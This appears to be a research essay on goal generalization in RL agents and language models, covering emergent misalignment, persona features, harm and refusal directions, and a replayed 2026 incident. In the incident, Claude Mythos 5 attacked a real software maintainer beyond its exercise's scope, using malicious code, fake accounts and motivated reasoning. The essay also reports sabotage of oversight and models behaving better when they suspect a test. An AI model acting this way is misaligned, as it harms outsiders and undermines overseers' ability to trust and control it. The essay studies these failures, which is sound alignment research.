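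The researchers also tried adding a value for each pair of features, such as "red and cross", and found that this version predicted worse than their main model. But the comparison changed two things at once. To limit the number of parameters, the version with pairs left out the effects that training on one feature can have on the value of another. The fairer comparison is with an additive model that leaves them out too:

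| Model | Average error on left-out training histories |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.368 |
| Additive, without effects between features | 0.179 |
| The same, with values for pairs | 0.164 |
| Additive, with effects between features | 0.153 |

Values for pairs of features did help, so the agents' preferences may not have been purely additive. Another check comes from Brown and Young, who fitted values directly to each agent's choices. Using one value per feature removed about 88 per cent of the error that a separate value for every object could remove. A sum of feature values is therefore a good approximation for these agents, though conjunctions of features may also matter.

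This is an unusually successful forecast of what agents will do with new objects, and it used no measurements from inside the networks. Its success doesn't show that the networks contain separate values for "red" and "cross", because other mechanisms could produce roughly additive choices. Each training history had only one random seed, so the study can't be used to estimate how often an agent would depart from the forecast by chance.

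### Shields without monsters

Adding up separate values is inadequate when the value of one thing depends on another. In Monster Gridworld, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys both itself and the shield. A shield is therefore valuable only when there are monsters.

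The researchers trained one agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters, and after that this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. "Collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" had earned nearly the same reward in training. Another agent, trained in 100-step episodes, experienced periods without monsters and learned to stop seeking shields once the monsters were gone.

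Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so an agent can have a goal without representing it internally. The first agent acted as if shields were valuable in themselves, but we can't tell from that alone whether it had a unit for the value of shields or a large set of habits for different situations.

More varied training helped in both CoinRun and Monster Gridworld, but random variation may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds still learned the wrong goal. If situations that separate two goals are rare, an agent can pursue the wrong one and lose little reward on average. The paper proposes concentrating training on levels with high regret, where the agent's reward is far below the best achievable. In theory, making the worst-case regret small enough rules out this kind of failure. Existing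 algorithms of this type made agents more robust but didn't always reach the theoretical ideal.

### Channels that track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze, so the goal had two properties, "cheese" and "top right". *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined how one of these agents represented these properties internally.

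About halfway through the network, each of 128 channels holds a grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers found by eye that eleven channels marked the position of the cheese, even in parts of the maze where it had never been during training. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, which probably made it much easier to generalize to these new positions.

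They tested the channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze and checking the agent's most likely move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. That move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation by hand, out of 32,768, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all eleven channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

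The network also had a partly separate tendency to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues calculated one vector for the presence of cheese and another for the corner. Subtracting the first made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and adding the second made it more likely to go to the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects. This is good evidence against a single "cheese in the top right" goal. However, each vector worked in only one direction, since adding the cheese vector didn't attract the agent more strongly and subtracting the corner vector didn't keep it away from the corner.

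Finding the channels did not tell the researchers which goal the agent would pursue in a new maze. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Knowing only that the network tracked cheese, they could have predicted that the agent would always go to it, and been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Adding three distances measured in the maze rather than the network, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, raised this to 82.4 per cent. The channels show where the cheese is, but predicting the agent's choice also requires knowing how strongly the cheese attracts it compared with the corner.

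More recent work tries to describe an agent's whole procedure for choosing moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. On one very large level, the network failed because the activations that held its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Adjusting the weights responsible let the plan extend further, and the network solved the level. This repair is stronger evidence of understanding than redirecting an agent, although it involves longer plans rather than new combinations of goals.

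### Goals that combine by design

Designers can also give an agent a built-in way to combine goals. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gave an agent general AND, OR and NOT operations that work on value functions, which estimate the total reward that will follow from an action.

An ordinary value function isn't suitable because it records only the best result available. If the nearest blue object is a circle and the nearest square is purple, the value functions for "blue" and "square" contain no information about a blue square further away. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train the agent to estimate a separate value for every possible goal, including those the current task doesn't reward. Let $Q_A(s, g, a)$ be the value, in task A, of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ on the way to goal $g$. Then

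$$Q_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(Q_A, Q_B),$$

$$Q_{\text{not } A} = Q_{\text{all}} + Q_{\text{none}} - Q_A,$$

where $Q_{\text{all}}$ is for a task that rewards every goal and $Q_{\text{none}}$ for one that rewards none.

In the example below, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 2 for a wanted object and −0.1 for an unwanted one. The table gives the value of going directly to each object.

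| Object | Steps | Blue | Square | Blue and square | Blue or square | Blue but not square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Blue circle | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Purple square | 3 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Purple circle | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The agent heads for the object with the highest value in the relevant column. For "blue and square", it walks past three nearer objects to reach the blue square. For "blue but not square", it first calculates "not square". The blue square is worth 1.4 if wanted and −0.7 if not. Adding these values and subtracting its value for "square" gives 1.4 − 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7. The agent then takes the minimum of each object's values for "blue" and "not square", and the blue circle has the highest result.

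Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in a video game with squares and circles in three colours. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares, or objects that were either blue or square but not both, without further training. Learning two such tasks is enough for an agent to follow all sixteen possible yes-or-no rules about two properties. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formulas to instructions in ordinary language.

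The guarantee applies only when all the tasks take place in the same environment, where an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, and differ only in the rewards for reaching goals. The full algebra also requires that there be only two possible rewards, one for wanted goals and one for unwanted ones. In supplementary experiments that broke some of these conditions, the agents still performed at or close to the optimum.

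### A list of known goals

The agent in the video game had already encountered blue squares when it learned the two original tasks. Only the instruction to collect nothing else was new. That earlier experience matters because, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, each goal has only two sets of values under the assumptions above, one for when it is wanted and one for when it isn't. An agent that has learned both sets for every goal needs no further value functions. It can combine "blue" with "square" by finding the objects that are on both the list of blue objects and the list of squares.

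Replacing the formulas with operations on lists gave equally good final performance, usually with less training in total. The algebra can't guarantee success on held-out objects, because an agent that has never encountered a blue square has no blue square on its lists and no value for the formulas to use. In the video game, the network receives a picture of the goal, so it might estimate a sensible value for an unfamiliar object. That would depend on how the network represents colour and shape, and the algebra assumes nothing about this.

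Lists of goals are also insufficient when actions have uncertain outcomes. For example, an agent might be able to walk ten steps to A, walk ten steps to B, or jump down a chute that leads to either with equal probability. It should walk if it wants only A, but jump if A and B are equally good. But the value function for A assigns a very low value to arriving at B, and vice versa, so the chute is not the highest-valued action under either function or under their maximum. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with $n$ goals, each of the $2^n - 1$ sets of goals that an agent might want can have a different best action.

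They also tested agents whose moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. In a maze with sixteen goals, both methods did worse as wrong moves became more common, but performance fell more with the original formulas. The researchers suspect that errors accumulate when an agent applies several operations in a row, especially NOT, which combines three imperfect estimates. The difference between the methods disappeared in the simpler video game.

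## Values learned by language models

Many rules that developers teach language models combine two properties, as the goal of the yellow-line agents does. For example, "help the user unless it harms a third party" has the form "help and not harm". Training can cover only some kinds of harm, so the rule is of limited use unless the model also applies it to other kinds.

Suppose a model manages the electricity in a house, and the owner asks it to cut the bill. It finds that a wiring mistake would let it draw power from a neighbour's battery. In training it learned to turn down requests involving weapons, fraud and malicious software, but it never met a case like this. The rule could be stored in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions:

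- One unit detects the kinds of harmful request that occurred in training. The battery isn't among them, so the unit stays inactive and the model takes the power.
- Separate features represent how much an action helps the user and how much it harms someone else, and the model adds up their values. It takes the power if the saving is large enough.
- A general operation lets any harm to a third party block the action. The model leaves the battery alone, however large the saving.

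If $h$ is the amount of help and $x$ is the amount of harm on a scale from 0 to 1, simple versions of the second and third arrangements are

$$V_{\text{sum}} = h - cx, \qquad V_{\text{block}} = h(1 - x),$$

where the model acts if $V$ is above zero. Let $c$ be 3, and suppose that no task in training had an $h$ above 2. Both versions then refuse every request with $x = 1$, so the training examples can't distinguish them. If the saving on the electricity bill is worth 5, the sum is 2 and the model takes the power, while the blocking version gives 0.

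A strict block isn't obviously better, because almost any useful action has a downside for somebody, and a developer may want the model to accept small harms for large benefits. Both versions also need a "harm" feature that responds to the neighbour's battery.

A model with such a feature may still not follow the rule. It can have the concept of harm and apply it correctly when asked for a judgment, yet not act on that judgment. Researchers can test for the concept by reading or editing the model's activations, test its judgment by asking it questions, and test its actions by giving it tasks.

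### Training on insecure code

Training a language model to do harm in one area can make it harmful in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight open-ended questions, it did so about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. If the model had a separate unit for each kind of harmful request, training it on insecure code should not have affected its answers to unrelated questions.

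In control experiments recounted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. So vulnerable code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model seems to have generalized something closer to a willingness to harm the person asking.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 prompts and counted only answers that were malicious, illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change.

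Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in four of these areas. The misbehaviour still spread in many of the areas, even though a reward carries much less information than an example to imitate. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it before fine-tuning.

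This is unwanted generalization from a narrow set of examples to very different situations. It is evidence against the idea that the model learned only a list of known cases. It is weaker evidence about the rule for third parties, because the insecure code and bad advice mostly harmed the user.

### Persona features

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units, trained on activations from the model's middle layer. They proceeded in three steps:

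1. Measure each unit's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 units that increased most.
2. Add each unit's direction to the original model's activations, and see which additions make its answers malicious.
3. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models, and see whether the malicious answers disappear.

The strongest of the ten units that stood out, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" unit, was active on text spoken by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Adding the unit's direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in the unit's activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in their experiments.

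The proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including some villains. Making a villain character more active raises the probability of insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens that character, and the model also picks up the villain's other behaviors. References to a "bad boy" persona even appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained o3-mini models.

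Other work also points to shared directions. Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, took a direction from one misaligned model and found that removing it also suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. Turner and others, as Wang and colleagues report, looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. The smallest they tried alters one weight matrix $W$ by adding a product of two vectors, so that the layer's output becomes

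$$W'x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

The change reads the activations along one direction, $a$, and writes to one direction, $b$, so it cannot store a long list of separate cases.

Emergent misalignment seems to involve several features. Several of the ten units in GPT-4o concerned sarcasm, and they had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona unit increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire unit did increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mix of misbehaviour as a model steered with any single unit. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar variety in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and role-playing jailbreaks, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering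 a single feature could still make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

None of these units is a conjunction like "insecure code and unsuspecting user". Misbehaviour should spread if the model relies on a general feature that affects many subjects, but not if it relies on a conjunction unit for the training examples. But both kinds of learning may have taken place. Wang and colleagues took a model that had been trained on insecure code and nearly eliminated its malicious answers by fine-tuning it on a little over a hundred examples of secure code, or on a similar amount of correct health advice. After further training of this kind, the model repaired with health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure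 code than the one repaired with secure code. Health advice seems to have reversed the general change but left more of the specific habit in place.

The toxic persona unit also gave some advance warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, the unit's activity rose substantially with only 5 per cent incorrect examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Malicious answers appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. The unit was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The second result is more impressive because the researchers had chosen the unit for its link to a different kind of misbehaviour.

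This is one of the few cases where an internal measurement revealed a problem that a behavioural test had missed. But the measurement wouldn't be enough to predict what the model does about the neighbour's battery, because the unit represents the character the model is playing, and even a well-meaning character can get a trade-off wrong.

### Harm and refusal as separate directions

To follow the rule "help and not harm", a language model must connect recognizing harm with declining to act. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness along a different direction in their activations from the one that controls whether they refuse a request. Earlier work had found the single refusal direction, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

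Researchers separated a model's classification of harm from its tendency to refuse by using a task in which the two lead to different answers. Given an instruction, the model must output "Certainly" if it is harmful and "No" if it is not. Classifying the instruction as harmful should therefore produce "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse favors "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made models classify harmless instructions as harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the classification.

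Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can refuse an instruction that it represents as harmless, so a refusal does not always mean that the model judged the instruction harmful.

We would expect two directions if a model had a separate part for harm, as the second and third arrangements require, but their existence doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other. A researcher could distinguish adding from blocking by keeping the harm in a request constant, increasing the request's benefit to the user, and checking whether the refusal direction becomes less active. The experiments also concern harmful instructions from a user, whereas in the battery example the instruction is harmless and the harm comes from a method the model finds itself.

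### The AISI replay

A security incident in July 2026 was a real case of that kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that involves retrieving a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

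During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. The attack may therefore have resulted from a factual mistake, in which case correcting the mistake should prevent it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access.

On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed language that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as sixteen clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was long-standing, that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise, and that an attack would affect real people. They gave the model each edited summary and either let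 it continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all sixteen clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

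A list of known harms doesn't explain this very well, since the model recognized the harm when asked. If the model blocked every action it judged harmful, it should have stopped after a few clarifications. If it weighed help against harm, the clarifications should have raised $x$ until the harm outweighed the help, unless $c$ was very small compared with the value of finishing the task. The remaining possibility is that the judgment it gave when asked didn't affect what it did while working. The base models that represented negated statements correctly but answered wrongly had a similar gap, though theirs was between representation and answer rather than between answer and action.

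The explicit prohibition worked much better than the description of harm, although the sixteen clarifications had already put the maintainer out of scope. Mythos 5 may therefore have responded more to a direct order than to the reason for it. Confirming this would require testing the order without the clarifications.

The design made it harder than usual for the model to stop. The edited summary presented the attack as already under way and listed further steps, so the model had to abandon a plan that it apparently treated as its own. Because the model had been assigned to attack computers, it had to distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones, which is harder than recognizing that attacks in general are harmful. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

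### Judgments that follow the plan

The two formulas treat help and harm as separate quantities. In Mythos 5, the estimate of harm seems to have depended on what the model was trying to do. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, and identified fifteen kinds of bad argument in their answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of these than any other model tested.

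The most common argument was that an AI must run the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same kind of file. Another argument used the principle that one shouldn't harm outsiders to justify attacking one. The reasoning was that responsible designers would never direct an attack at a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

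Mythos 5 also stated more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on, even with all sixteen clarifications in its summary. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in those 25 runs for evidence that the maintainer was connected to the exercise. It judged that the observations counted against a connection in 18 runs, were neutral in 6 and supported a connection in 1.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model complete its tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they lack details of the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment problems behind the summer's incidents, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning distorts the model's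 judgment of harm, whereas a model with the second problem recognizes the harm and acts anyway. The replay contains signs of both problems.

In many runs, models attacked without explicitly reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in 11 to 57 per cent of the replays that included an attack, depending on the model.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between judgment and action. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models and slight or absent in the others. Asking about harm to real people may itself prompt a model to consider harm, in which case its answer overstates how much it considered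 harm while working.

### Evidence that principles carry over

Whatever went wrong afterwards, most of the models in the same experiments consistently recognized that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. They could apply a general idea of harm to an unusual case that probably didn't closely resemble their training examples.

There is also evidence that written principles can affect how a model acts in new situations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about a short set of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. On 26 evaluations that differed from its training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A model that had only memorized the training cases should not have improved so much.

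Newer models also did better in AISI's tests. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the explanations models gave in their written reasoning when they did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
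| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never attacked, and they mostly gave the right reason. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

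GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but gave different reasons for stopping, which suggests they might behave differently in other settings. A model that stops because it can't open an account might go ahead once it has one. In the replay of the July incident, where the account already existed, GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack and Opus 5.5 did not. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued it, although they had usually given harm or scope as their reason for stopping in the other exercises. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in several ways, including what counts as an attack, but it suggests that the principle a model states in one setting does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

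In both sets of encouraging results, the models may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that their models often recognized alignment tests, and that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs, but the later Anthropic models considered it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. If a model applies its principles only when it suspects a test, it has in effect learned to respond to the conjunction "harmful and observed" rather than to harm alone.

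The replay relied on the models' written reasoning and answers, either of which may misrepresent what influenced their actions. Activations could help to separate the explanations. A researcher could measure a harmfulness direction like the one Zhao and colleagues found while a model carries on with the attack, and again while it answers a question about it. If the direction were active both times, the model would be representing the harm and going ahead regardless. If it were active only during the question, the model would have the concept but not be applying it to its own plan. The direction was found in responses to users' instructions, so the researcher would first have to test whether it responds in the same way to actions that a model is planning itself.
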